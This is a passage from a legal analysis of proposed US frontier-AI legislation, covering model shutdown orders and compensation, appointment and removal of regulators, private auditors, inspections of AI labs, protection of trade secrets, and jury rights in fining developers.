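The Fifth Amendment also forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". If officials seized a model's weights, as the 2024 model act would allow, the developer would have a good claim for payment, at least if the government kept or used them. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that this rule protects personal property as well as land, and that the government could not make raisin growers hand over part of their crop without paying for it.

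A shutdown order leaves the weights with the developer. The closest precedent on compensation is *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958). In 1942 the government ordered most gold mines to close, hoping the miners would instead produce copper and other metals for the war. The mines stayed closed for nearly three years. The Court denied the owners compensation because the government had not occupied or used the mines. It also stressed that the country had been at war, so the case would be a weaker precedent in peacetime.

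In peacetime, courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), weighing a regulation's economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. Temporary restrictions seldom count as takings. In *Tahoe-Sierra v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation, reasoning that land recovers its value when a ban ends.

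That reasoning fits an AI model poorly. Suppose a model earns nearly all its revenue in the year before a better one replaces it. A provisional order followed by one final order under the July FRONTIER text could last 135 days, more than a third of that year, and the developer could not recover the lost sales. But in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court remarked that owners of personal property should expect that new rules may make it worthless. The government has also never had to pay people for stopping them from endangering others. A developer would almost certainly lose if its model was dangerous, and would probably lose even if the model turned out to be harmless, though its case would be more sympathetic.

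Congress could choose to compensate developers anyway. Federal law compensates farmers when the Agriculture Department orders them to destroy diseased livestock, which gives them a reason to report outbreaks early. A similar payment to developers that promptly report problems would give them the same incentive. It should cover only part of the loss, because full compensation would give companies less reason to prevent problems.

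### Preventing abuse without losing speed

Critics object to emergency powers mainly because a president could misuse them. Chilson called the 2024 model act the "most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" of his career, and the Cato Institute's Will Duffield called it "abjectly unconstitutional", both in posts quoted by thezvi. Duffield's objection that the whole act is a prior restraint assumes that training and releasing models is speech, but the concern about misuse applies whether or not it is. The power to shut down a company's main product, even if never used, could make the company careful about criticizing the administration.

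The sponsors reply that the government will act in an emergency with or without the bill. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June, and the bill would give the government "clear authority and process." thezvi similarly asks what critics would want a president to do about an AI system that posed an imminent threat to the country. He accepts that governments may invent emergencies to gain power, but thinks it would be worse for them to use the same power under another name.

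The June order gives both sides some support. The government acted against a company it was already fighting and gave no evidence in its letter, but it did so without an emergency statute. A new law might therefore restrain officials more than it empowers them, provided they cannot use the old law instead when the new one is inconvenient.

The AI Kill Switch Act has no such provision. The July FRONTIER text would make its emergency section the "exclusive means" for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could avoid this limit by giving a different reason for the restriction. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June letter cited foreign military intelligence and did not predict a catastrophe, so the department could argue that the clause would not have applied. The clause should also cover orders based on a model's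 dangerous capabilities, whatever legal label the official uses, with an exception for ordinary export controls on particular foreign buyers.

The best protection against abuse would be a short time limit that only a judge could extend. Federal judges can already issue something similar, the temporary restraining order, which normally lasts no more than 14 days when issued without notice to the other side. An AI statute could let the Secretary shut down a model immediately for 14 days, and require the government to prove its case to a federal judge to keep it offline longer. The judge could examine classified evidence in private and give the company an unclassified summary.

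A judge might wrongly release a dangerous model, as some safety advocates would object. But this design would give the government two weeks to gather evidence while the public was protected, which Anthropic's original draft would not guarantee. A judge who needed more time could keep the order in place until the hearing ended. The larger risk is that evaluators may need more than 14 days to understand a new capability. Congress could allow one extension if the evaluators submitted a sworn statement describing the tests still to be done.

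The statute should also require the least disruptive order that would work. The AI Kill Switch Act directs officials to consider damage to critical infrastructure when they write their general rules, but not when they order a particular shutdown. Turning off a model that hospitals rely on could itself hurt people. If the danger is that a model helps hackers, the Secretary should have to explain in writing why disabling its hacking abilities or suspending the suspicious accounts would not be enough.

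## Who may run the licensing agency and its private auditors

Under both House bills, a Senate-confirmed Cabinet secretary would issue emergency orders. The July FRONTIER text would leave most of the routine work to an Under Secretary, who needs no Senate confirmation and would write the rules, and to private auditors, who would examine the largest developers. The Constitution restricts how officials are appointed and who can fire them, and it limits how much government power a private company may exercise.

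### Principal and inferior officers

The Appointments Clause, in Article II, covers "Officers of the United States", meaning people who hold a continuing federal position and exercise significant authority under federal law. The president nominates principal officers, such as Cabinet secretaries, and the Senate must confirm them. Congress may let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint inferior officers without Senate confirmation. The clause does not cover ordinary employees.

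Whether an officer is inferior depends mostly on supervision, and an inferior officer can have a very important job. *Edmond v. United States* (1997) concerned judges on the Coast Guard's criminal appeals court, whom the Secretary of Transportation had appointed. They could uphold long prison sentences, but a superior could remove them at will and a higher court could reverse them. The Supreme Court held that they were inferior officers because Senate-confirmed officials directed and supervised their work "at some level".

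In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court found that patent judges had too little supervision. The Secretary of Commerce appointed the judges, who could cancel a company's patent, and no one else in the executive branch could reverse their decisions. The Court kept the judges but gave the Senate-confirmed head of the patent office the power to review their decisions.

The most recent major case is the Supreme Court's *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025). A task force of 16 volunteer experts recommends preventive health services, such as cancer screening, and most insurers must cover the services it rates highly at no cost to patients. The Secretary of Health and Human Services had appointed the experts, but a Texas business argued that they needed Senate confirmation because the statute calls them "independent". The Court disagreed by six votes to three, because the Secretary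 could fire the experts at will and had at least a year to block a recommendation before it bound insurers.

### The Under Secretary for AI Security

The Under Secretary would certainly be an officer, because he or she would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and grant and revoke auditors' licenses. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives lets the Secretary of Commerce appoint the Under Secretary and says nothing about removal. Courts have presumed since 1839 that a department head who appoints an officer may also dismiss that officer. The challengers in *Braidwood* could not name any principal officer in the executive branch whom someone other than the president could remove at will. The Under Secretary's appointment is therefore probably valid.

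A developer could still challenge this arrangement, because the bill does not expressly authorize the Secretary to review the Under Secretary's rules. The Supreme Court left open whether the power to remove an officer at will is enough by itself, since the health secretary could also review the officers' decisions. The bill's emergency section gives the Secretary final authority, even if the Under Secretary disagrees. The rulemaking section has no similar provision, so a developer could argue that Congress meant to give the Under Secretary final authority over rules. The Secretary might also have little time to intervene, because many federal rules can take effect 30 days after publication.

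The government's best answer is a 1950 reorganization plan that transferred the functions of most other Commerce Department officers to the Secretary. In *Braidwood*, the Court read a similar 1966 plan to cover functions Congress created decades later. That reading, together with the power to fire the Under Secretary, would probably be enough.

Congress should not leave this to litigation, though, because a court could overturn the Under Secretary's decisions if the appointment was invalid. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), an investment adviser won a new hearing before a different official because the judge in his case had not been properly appointed. Congress could remove most of the risk by adding one sentence that makes the Under Secretary's rules and licensing decisions subject to the Secretary's review.

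Senate confirmation would also remove the problem, and the Commerce under secretary who runs export controls must already be confirmed by the Senate. But the FRONTIER rules are due 180 days after enactment, and a slow confirmation could use up most of that time.

### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Constitution does not mention any power to remove officials except impeachment. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that President Wilson could dismiss the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that a statute required. The Court reasoned that because the president must see that the laws are carried out, he has to control the officials who carry them out.

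Nine years later the Court made a large exception. President Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the FTC, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled against Roosevelt because it considered the commission's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" rather than executive. Congress later created many more commissions whose members had, or were assumed to have, similar protection.

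In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Court narrowed the exception by striking down job protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. But the lead opinion suggested that Congress could turn the bureau into a multimember commission. Until this year, sponsors of an AI regulator could reasonably have hoped to set it up as such a commission.

That option is now gone. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld her removal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a congressional mandate against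 private parties, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". That includes writing binding rules, deciding cases within the agency and suing companies.

The justices disagreed about what the First Congress decided in 1789, when it created the first executive departments and accepted that the president could remove their heads. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that Congress had decided only that the president had this power, and had left open whether later Congresses could limit it. Roberts replied that the two questions are the same, because Congress cannot reduce a power that comes from the Constitution. His reply works only if the First Congress decided that the Constitution gave the president this power, but some members thought Congress was free to assign it as it liked.

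### What remains of an independent AI commission

An agency that licenses AI models would write rules and decide applications, so the president could fire its leaders at will. Congress could still create the oversight body that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023, but it could not make that body independent of the president, as they intended. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the usual model for AI licensing, probably cannot be independent of the president either. The ruling has little effect on the 2026 bills, which already give their main powers to departments whose secretaries the president can fire.

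The Supreme Court left open a few exceptions, including one for the Federal Reserve, which the majority compared to the First and Second Banks of the United States. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court ruled against Trump's removal of a Federal Reserve governor. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) calls that decision narrow because the Court faulted the administration for not letting the governor argue her case. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes it more broadly, as upholding the governors' job protection. On either reading, an AI commission has no comparable founding-era predecessor.

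The more useful exception is for bodies that exercise no executive power. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, such as gathering information. Congress could therefore set up a protected office to test frontier models and publish the results, while leaving the licensing decision to the Secretary of Commerce. A Secretary who approved a model that had publicly failed would face pressure to explain the decision.

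The office's results could not bind the Secretary. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court struck down a law that let the Comptroller General, whom only Congress can remove, dictate spending cuts to the president. The office might also have trouble forcing companies to hand over their models, because compelling private parties looks much more like executive power.

Sponsors who ignore the ruling could end up giving the president the sweeping powers they meant for an independent AI commission. When courts have found officials' protection from being fired invalid, they have usually struck down only that protection and kept the rest of the agency. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in his concurrence that Congress may need a veto-proof majority to take such powers back. Members of Congress who would trust only an independent commission with the power to refuse licenses should therefore write into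 the statute that the power lapses if a court strikes down the commissioners' protection.

### Licenses as political favors

A president could tell the Secretary of Commerce to refuse a license to a laboratory whose chief executive has criticized him, and could immediately fire a Secretary who objected. Sotomayor warned that some decisions should not depend on who is "disfavored or owed a favor" by those in office. Gorsuch, though he joined the majority, raised a similar concern. He wrote that a business might survive one hostile agency but not several coordinated by the White House. Anthropic has already faced a Pentagon blacklist and a Commerce Department export order from the same administration.

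Roberts answered that independent agencies were never free of politics, and that they listened more to Congress and left voters unable to tell whom to blame. Humphrey's own career supports Roberts. According to Gorsuch, Humphrey owed his seat largely to party loyalty and had ties to lumber companies that the FTC had investigated. But elections are a poor check on a single licensing decision. Voters may never hear that the government refused a license, especially if the tests were classified, and few would choose a president because of it.

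The Congressional Research Service lists some tools Congress still has, including quorum and supermajority voting requirements, but these work badly for licensing. After the firings, the FTC had only two members. A licensing commission that lost its quorum this way could not approve any applications, so the president could halt the whole industry by leaving seats empty. If the statute instead made approval automatic when the commission could not act, dangerous models would receive licenses.

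A better protection would be to have career evaluators test the model and issue a written decision, which the Secretary could reverse only in a published opinion that addressed their findings. In *Arthrex*, Roberts called this kind of arrangement "almost-universal" for executive-branch adjudication. Congress could also forbid officials to pressure the evaluators while a case is pending. Military law gave the judges in *Edmond* that protection, and the Court still considered them adequately supervised. A president could fire a Secretary who refused to reverse the evaluators, but a judge reviewing a politically motivated reversal would have the evaluators' decision and the Secretary's opinion as evidence.

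Whether Congress could also protect the evaluators' jobs is less certain. The Court has twice allowed limits on firing certain inferior officers, and *Slaughter* did not expressly address such limits. Evaluators with narrow technical duties would have a much better claim to protection than an Under Secretary who makes policy.

### When private parties may exercise public power

The Constitution also limits Congress's ability to keep politics out by giving some of the work to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal, acting with representatives of most of its miners, set maximum working hours for every mine. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it let some companies regulate their competitors.

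Congress then rewrote the law so that boards of coal producers only proposed minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the industry boards worked under the commission and did not set the prices themselves. A private body may therefore help regulate an industry if a government agency keeps real control.

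Courts have recently considered how much control a federal agency must have over a private rule-writer in litigation over horse racing. In 2020 Congress let a private nonprofit write safety and anti-doping rules for thoroughbred racing, under FTC oversight. The Fifth Circuit struck down the arrangement in 2022 because the FTC could reject rules that conflicted with the statute but could not change rules on policy grounds. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks, and the court later upheld the rulemaking system.

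The appeals courts still disagreed about enforcement. The Fifth Circuit held in 2024 that the nonprofit could not investigate and punish racehorse owners and trainers when the FTC reviewed its decisions only at the end of the process. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits upheld the arrangement, partly because the FTC could use its rulemaking power to control enforcement in advance. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

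That case, which upheld the federal telephone subsidy, also involved a private company, which estimates how much money the subsidy fund will need each quarter. The FCC uses the estimate to set what carriers pay. The challengers said the FCC nearly always accepted the company's figures. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, found no improper delegation, because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget, writes the rules it follows and can revise its projections. An agency can thus agree with a private adviser most of the time without giving up control. In her concurrence, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson doubted that the ban on private delegation is a separate constitutional rule.

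### Auditors that only report

The FRONTIER Act's use of private auditors, called IVOs, carries little legal risk under these cases. An IVO would recommend corrections and send its report to the Under Secretary. It could refer violations to the Attorney General, but it could not fine a developer or stop a release. The bill penalizes a developer for failing to hire an IVO or respond to its report, but has no separate penalty for rejecting its advice. The Under Secretary could also order another assessment to check an IVO's findings.

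The auditors probably would not be federal officers either. The health experts in *Braidwood* were not officers while their recommendations were only advice, but they became officers after a 2010 law required insurers to follow the recommendations. An AI statute could likewise turn auditors into officers by making their recommendations binding.

The MONITOR Act comes closer to that line, because its regulator would rely on IVOs when deciding whether to approve a model. If a failing report automatically blocked a release, a private company would in effect refuse the license. The regulator should have to reach its own conclusion and be free to reject the report.

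The *Carter Coal* concern about competitors also applies to auditors, since a laboratory could use an auditor it controlled to hold back a rival. The FRONTIER text requires each IVO to show its independence from the AI industry and disclose its funding. But the developer would choose and pay its own auditor, so the more likely bias is toward leniency.

The bill makes this worse by protecting licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The protection is probably constitutional, and few firms might take the work without it. But the main penalty for a careless auditor would be losing its license.

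### A FINRA for AI

Some people in government and industry prefer a stronger private body, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a nonprofit corporation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) lists Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the idea's supporters. Laboratories would have to join and pay for the body, which would examine models before release and monitor them afterwards. Its rules would have the force of law, but could be appealed to a federal agency and then to the courts.

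Such a body could pay industry salaries and change its tests faster than a department can change its rules. It would also have much more power than an IVO, because it could punish a laboratory that ignored it.

The Washington Legal Foundation, the pro-business legal group that employs Morgan, considers FINRA itself unconstitutional. It argues, including in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*, that the people who examine firms, enforce federal securities law and write rules for FINRA were not appointed in the way the Appointments Clause requires.

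FINRA's defenders reply that the SEC's supervision solves the problem. The SEC can reject or change FINRA's rules and review its penalties, much as the coal commission could overrule the producers' boards. Appeals courts relied on that supervision for decades when they rejected delegation challenges to FINRA's predecessor.

The reply is convincing on delegation but does not fully answer Morgan. Supervision makes an officer inferior, and inferior officers still need a proper appointment. Defenders must therefore also show that FINRA's staff are not federal officers. They can argue that the staff work for a private corporation and that the SEC makes the final decision. That argument is respectable, but it is harder to make when a FINRA penalty takes effect before the SEC has reviewed it.

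*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) involved a penalty of that kind. FINRA accused Alpine, a Utah brokerage, of defying an order to stop practices such as charging customers $5,000 a month per account. It began a fast-track proceeding to expel Alpine. A broker generally needs FINRA membership to deal with the public, so expulsion would have put Alpine out of business before the SEC could review the case. The D.C. Circuit held that letting FINRA expel Alpine before SEC review was probably an unlawful private delegation, and barred the expulsion until the SEC had reviewed it or the time to seek review had expired. The court did not decide the Appointments Clause question.

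An AI body that could order a laboratory to withdraw its main model months before the Commerce Department reviewed the order would have the same defect. Its penalties should not take effect until the department has reviewed them, and only the Secretary should be able to shut down a model immediately. The department should also be able to rewrite the body's rules and stop its investigations, which would answer the objections in the horse-racing cases.

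Supervision would matter even more for AI than for stockbrokers. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no small group can easily run it for its own benefit, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. If those companies controlled the board, they could write testing rules that a new competitor could not afford to follow, which is close to what the Supreme Court condemned in *Carter Coal*.

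Congress could avoid most of these problems by copying a different financial regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of public companies. It too is a nonprofit corporation with industry funding, but the SEC appoints its members. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on firing them and then upheld their appointment as inferior officers. An AI version whose members the Secretary of Commerce could appoint and dismiss would answer Morgan's objection and give the president the same control over the body as over any other part of the department.

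## Inspections, trade secrets and fines

A licensing agency will need access to AI laboratories, because developers know far more about their models than officials do. Under the bills, inspectors and evaluators would go into companies, and companies that broke the rules would face fines. The Fourth Amendment limits the inspections, and the Seventh Amendment may entitle a company facing a fine to a jury trial. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause affects what the government may do with the trade secrets it learns.

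### When an inspector needs a warrant

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a federal safety inspector asked to look around the working areas of an electrical and plumbing company in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the company. Its president, Bill Barlow, refused to let the inspector in without a warrant. The statute authorized the inspection, but the Supreme Court ruled for Barlow five to three.

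This kind of warrant is fairly easy to get because the inspector only has to show that the agency chose the business under a neutral plan, such as one based on accident rates in the industry. The inspector does not need evidence of a violation. A judge can still stop officials from picking a company because they dislike it, and AI developers have reason to be concerned about such targeting.

The Court makes an exception to the warrant requirement for closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, and warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulation. The statute must also substitute for a warrant by giving owners notice that they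 are subject to inspection and limiting the inspections' time, place and scope.

*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) narrowed the exception for closely regulated industries. A city ordinance made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, and an owner who refused could spend six months in jail. The Court struck it down five to four because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. Hotels needed licenses and had to follow many rules, but the majority did not consider them closely regulated. It noted that the Court had put only four industries in that category in 45 years: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It reasoned that hotels, unlike those businesses, pose no clear and significant risk to the public.

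### The Kill Switch Act's audits

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a company that receives an emergency order to confirm that it has obeyed. The Secretary of Homeland Security would then have to check by "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". The bill does not specify when inspectors may come or what they may examine, so it probably fails the third *Burger* condition. But it also doesn't say that they may enter without a warrant, so a court would probably uphold the provision and require a warrant whenever a company refused entry. The order would be a good reason to issue one, and a judge could do so the same day. If people were in immediate danger, inspectors could enter without waiting for a warrant.

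The provision's duty to inspect begins "upon a confirmation", so a company that never confirms anything does not trigger it. The Secretary could still investigate such a company and issue subpoenas, but the bill should require an inspection whether or not the company reports that it has complied. It should also require companies to admit inspectors who have a warrant. The bill requires the Secretary to inspect but does not require the company to cooperate, and a company facing a fine for refusing would argue that it had no duty to do so.

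Under *Patel*, a company must be able to contest a demand for records before it faces a penalty for refusing. The bill allows fines of up to $2 million a day for violating its general provisions, and it does not pause them while a judge considers an objection to a subpoena. The fines should start only after a court has ordered the company to comply.

### Evaluators who never leave

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI draft would go further and embed government evaluators inside AI companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar proposal for independent examiners, based on federal oversight of large financial institutions and nuclear plants. It also cites the Pentagon, which stations staff inside contractors' factories to watch weapons being built. The Pentagon example is the weakest legally, because those manufacturers agreed to the arrangement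 when they accepted government contracts.

A warrant like the one in *Barlow's* authorizes a particular inspection, so it would be poorly suited to authorizing a permanent government presence. The government would therefore have to show that frontier AI is a closely regulated industry or that developers had consented.

The Supreme Court has largely answered the objection developers would raise, that they could reasonably expect privacy because nobody had regulated their industry in this way before. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which upheld warrantless inspections of mines, the Court said that a long history of regulation could not be the only test, because the government could then never inspect a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, without a warrant. The SAFE draft would require frontier developers to meet detailed federal safety standards because their products might cause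 a catastrophe, which looks much more like mining than hotel-keeping. The case for warrantless inspections is weaker under the Kill Switch Act, which imposes only a few duties.

Even in a closely regulated industry, inspections need limits. The statute should give evaluators access to the model, its test results and the company's safety records, but not to matters such as pricing and merger plans. It should also restrict their access to users' conversations. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that the police generally need a warrant to get a phone company's records of a customer's movements, so users may have Fourth Amendment rights of their own in what they tell a chatbot. Evaluators can do most of their work without those conversations, using prompts they write themselves.

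Remote monitoring might be less intrusive than stationing an official at the company. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld a rule requiring trucks to carry electronic devices that log drivers' hours, partly because trucking is closely regulated. A similar device could record how much computing power a training run used, without copying the model.

### Inspection as a condition of a license

Congress could also require every license applicant to agree to inspections. The Court has often described regulated businesses as consenting to them. In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), it reasoned that a gun dealer who accepts a federal license knows that inspectors will come. In *Wyman v. James* (1971), it let New York end a mother's welfare payments after she refused a caseworker's home visit, stressing that she had lost only the payments and that refusing was not a crime.

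The government cannot demand whatever concessions it likes in exchange for a license. Under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, it cannot burden a constitutional right so heavily that people are forced to give it up. Unlike a welfare payment, an AI license would restore, in return for concessions, a freedom that developers had before the law passed. A frontier developer that lost its license might have no business left.

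The most important factor would probably be how closely the condition relates to the license. The government has a good reason to insist on testing a model before licensing its release, but not to demand access to every employee's messages. The safest statute would let a company withdraw its consent and give up the license without also paying a fine. Officials who still wanted to enter would then need a warrant. Consent of this kind should give the SAFE draft's evaluators a legal basis for access even if a court decided that frontier AI was not yet a closely regulated industry.

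### When disclosure becomes a taking

During inspections, evaluators would see information that is very valuable to competitors. Model weights and test methods can be trade secrets under state law if their secrecy makes them valuable and the company takes reasonable care to protect them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may have to pay when it discloses them.

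Monsanto made pesticides, and federal law required it to submit health and safety data before selling them. The company had spent more than $23 million developing this data, and it objected when the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to use the data to assess competitors' products and to publish some of it. The Court's answer depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. From 1972 to 1978, the statute let companies mark information as a trade secret and guaranteed its confidentiality, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. There was no such guarantee before 1972. After 1978, the statute specified how the agency would use and disclose companies' data, and Monsanto had no claim because it had submitted its data knowing this.

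An AI law that required developers to show test results to officials in confidence would therefore not take the developers' property, because the information would keep nearly all its value. If the law promised confidentiality and an official then published a developer's weights, the developer would have a very strong claim for compensation, since the secret would be permanently lost. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court refused to block the disclosures in advance because the company could sue for compensation afterwards. Compensation would do little to address concerns about who had downloaded the weights.

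Congress might try to avoid paying by announcing in advance that it will publish whatever developers submit. *Monsanto* seems to allow this, but the Court has since read the case more narrowly. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government argued that raisin growers had accepted its terms by choosing to sell their crop. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that selling raisins, unlike a permit to sell dangerous pesticides, is not a valuable government benefit.

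A frontier model that can help people make weapons is closer to the pesticide. But in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected the same argument about tobacco, which is undoubtedly dangerous. It struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies submit their ingredient lists, which the state could then publish. A rule that required developers to publish their weights would face a serious takings claim. Publishing a summary of the dangers found in a test would be much legally safer if the statute said in advance that the summary would be published.

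The AI Kill Switch Act exempts nonpublic information that companies submit from disclosure under federal and state freedom-of-information laws. A journalist or a rival therefore cannot demand it, but an exemption of this kind normally still allows the agency to release it. The bill also covers only information that a company has "submitted", so it might not protect notes that an inspector made on site. The Trade Secrets Act already makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, but *Monsanto* held that this general law is not a promise of confidentiality to the company.

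A better clause would cover everything officials learn, forbid them to share it with competitors, and specify which results will be made public. It should also bar evaluators from joining a rival laboratory for a period after they leave, because they will remember much of what they learned. The most useful protection for weights is to have evaluators test the model on the developer's own servers, so that the government never holds a copy that could leak.

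### Fines without a jury

Inspectors who find a violation will want a penalty, but the Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law" worth more than twenty dollars, and agency hearings have no juries. For decades this was rarely a problem. In *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), the Supreme Court let an agency fine a roofing company $600 over an unsafe roof opening after a worker's death. The Court held that Congress could assign such cases to an agency because it had created a safety duty unknown to the common law.

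*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) changed the law. The Securities and Exchange Commission had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors. After a hearing before one of its own judges, it ordered him and his firm to pay a $300,000 penalty. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had a right to a jury. It gave most weight to the remedy, because courts of law, with juries, traditionally imposed penalties meant to punish. The Court also found that the claim closely resembled ordinary fraud.

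The government relied on an exception for "public rights", which covers disputes that officials may decide without a jury. The Court has never fully defined the category, but it includes disputes over taxes, immigration, foreign commerce, public benefits and patents. The majority refused to extend the exception to securities fraud. It distinguished *Atlas Roofing* and called that decision's definition of public rights circular, but did not overrule it.

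The duties in the Kill Switch Act are closer to those in *Atlas Roofing*. No common-law court ordered anyone to keep a machine capable of stopping inference, and the requirement resembles a building code provision. A challenger would answer that the fines are meant to punish and that failing to control a dangerous product resembles negligence. The Fifth Circuit accepted a similar comparison when it threw out a fine against AT&T in 2025.

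### The Supreme Court's 2026 decision

That case reached the Supreme Court together with one about Verizon. AT&T and Verizon had sold customers' location data through intermediaries to firms that offered services such as roadside assistance. According to news reports, a Missouri sheriff had obtained location data by uploading irrelevant documents in place of a warrant. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found that the companies had failed to protect the data and ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million. Both paid and then argued that *Jarkesy* entitled them to a jury.

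On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8-1 for the agency in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FCC's orders do not oblige anyone to pay. The agency cannot seize a company's assets, charge interest, or hold an unpaid order against the company in other proceedings. To collect, the Justice Department must sue within five years and prove the whole case again to a jury, which need not defer to the agency's findings. The SEC, by contrast, could have garnished Jarkesy's wages. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented because he would have returned the companies' money, but he accepted the majority's reading of the Seventh Amendment.

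Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* points out that the statute expressly gave the companies a trial before the government could enforce the penalties. *AT&T* therefore helps only agencies whose statutes do the same. The decision did not resolve whether *Atlas Roofing* still protects an agency that can collect its own fines.

### The Kill Switch Act's two routes

The Kill Switch Act gives the government two ways to punish a company. After notice and a hearing, the Secretary may assess a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Three days at the higher maximum would exceed AT&T's penalty. The Secretary may instead refer the case to the Attorney General, who can sue in federal district court.

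The bill does not require the government to sue to collect a penalty, and it provides no fresh trial. Federal debt-collection law generally lets agencies recover what they are owed in other ways, for example by withholding money the government owes the debtor. The Secretary must also consider a company's "previous violations" when setting a fine, and nothing limits these to violations that a court has confirmed. An unpaid order could therefore increase the next fine, although the FCC's statute forbids using unpaid orders in this way.

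A court could save the provision by treating the assessment of the fine as a preliminary step and requiring the government to sue to collect it. The government could also defend the provision under *Atlas Roofing*. Both arguments are reasonable, but Congress doesn't need to rely on either while it can still change the wording, and requiring the government to sue in court is clearly safer. In such a suit, the company could have a jury decide whether it broke the law. Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), the judge may then set the amount of the fine.

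Jury trials would delay fines. A civil case can easily take two or three years to reach a jury, and by then an AI company may have replaced the model several times. But agencies can be slow too: the FCC's case began with news reports in 2018, and the agency took four years to get from its first formal notices to its final orders in 2024. A dangerous model could go offline before the verdict, because the shutdown order takes effect at once and the Attorney General could ask a judge for an injunction, which does not require a jury. Daily penalties could also keep adding up during the lawsuit, so a company would gain little by stalling unless it expected to be bankrupt by the end.

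If the government had to prove to a jury that a model failed a classified hacking test, it might drop the case to keep the test secret. The Kill Switch Act reduces this problem by sending challenges to a shutdown order to the D.C. Circuit, so a jury would need to decide only whether the company had disobeyed the order.

The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) notes that relying on lawsuits also gives the Justice Department more control, because it may decline a case if it lacks staff or has other priorities. Congress could let the AI regulator bring its own suits. It could also let the company choose between an agency hearing and federal court. Many companies would probably choose the hearing, which is cheaper, and a company that chose it freely could hardly object to the lack of a jury. The July FRONTIER text already requires the Attorney General to collect fines in court,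 and the SAFE draft's sponsors, who have promised civil penalties, could copy that requirement.

### Excessive fines

The Eighth Amendment forbids "excessive fines", though the Supreme Court has never decided whether that protects corporations. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), customs inspectors stopped a man leaving the country with $357,144 in unreported cash, and the government tried to keep all of it. The Court held that a fine is excessive if it is grossly disproportionate to the offense, and ruled for him because the money was lawful and his failure to report it had caused little harm. A fine of $20 million a day for keeping a deadly model online would almost certainly pass this test. A company that filed an incident report 30 days late could owe $60 million under the lower limit, and it would have a much better argument that its fine was excessive if nobody had been hurt. The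 bill tells the Secretary to consider the gravity of the violation and the company's good faith, and it forgives trivial violations that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. Because of those provisions, a challenge to the maximum fines themselves would probably fail, so a company would have to wait until it was fined and then challenge the amount.

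## Challenging a license decision in court

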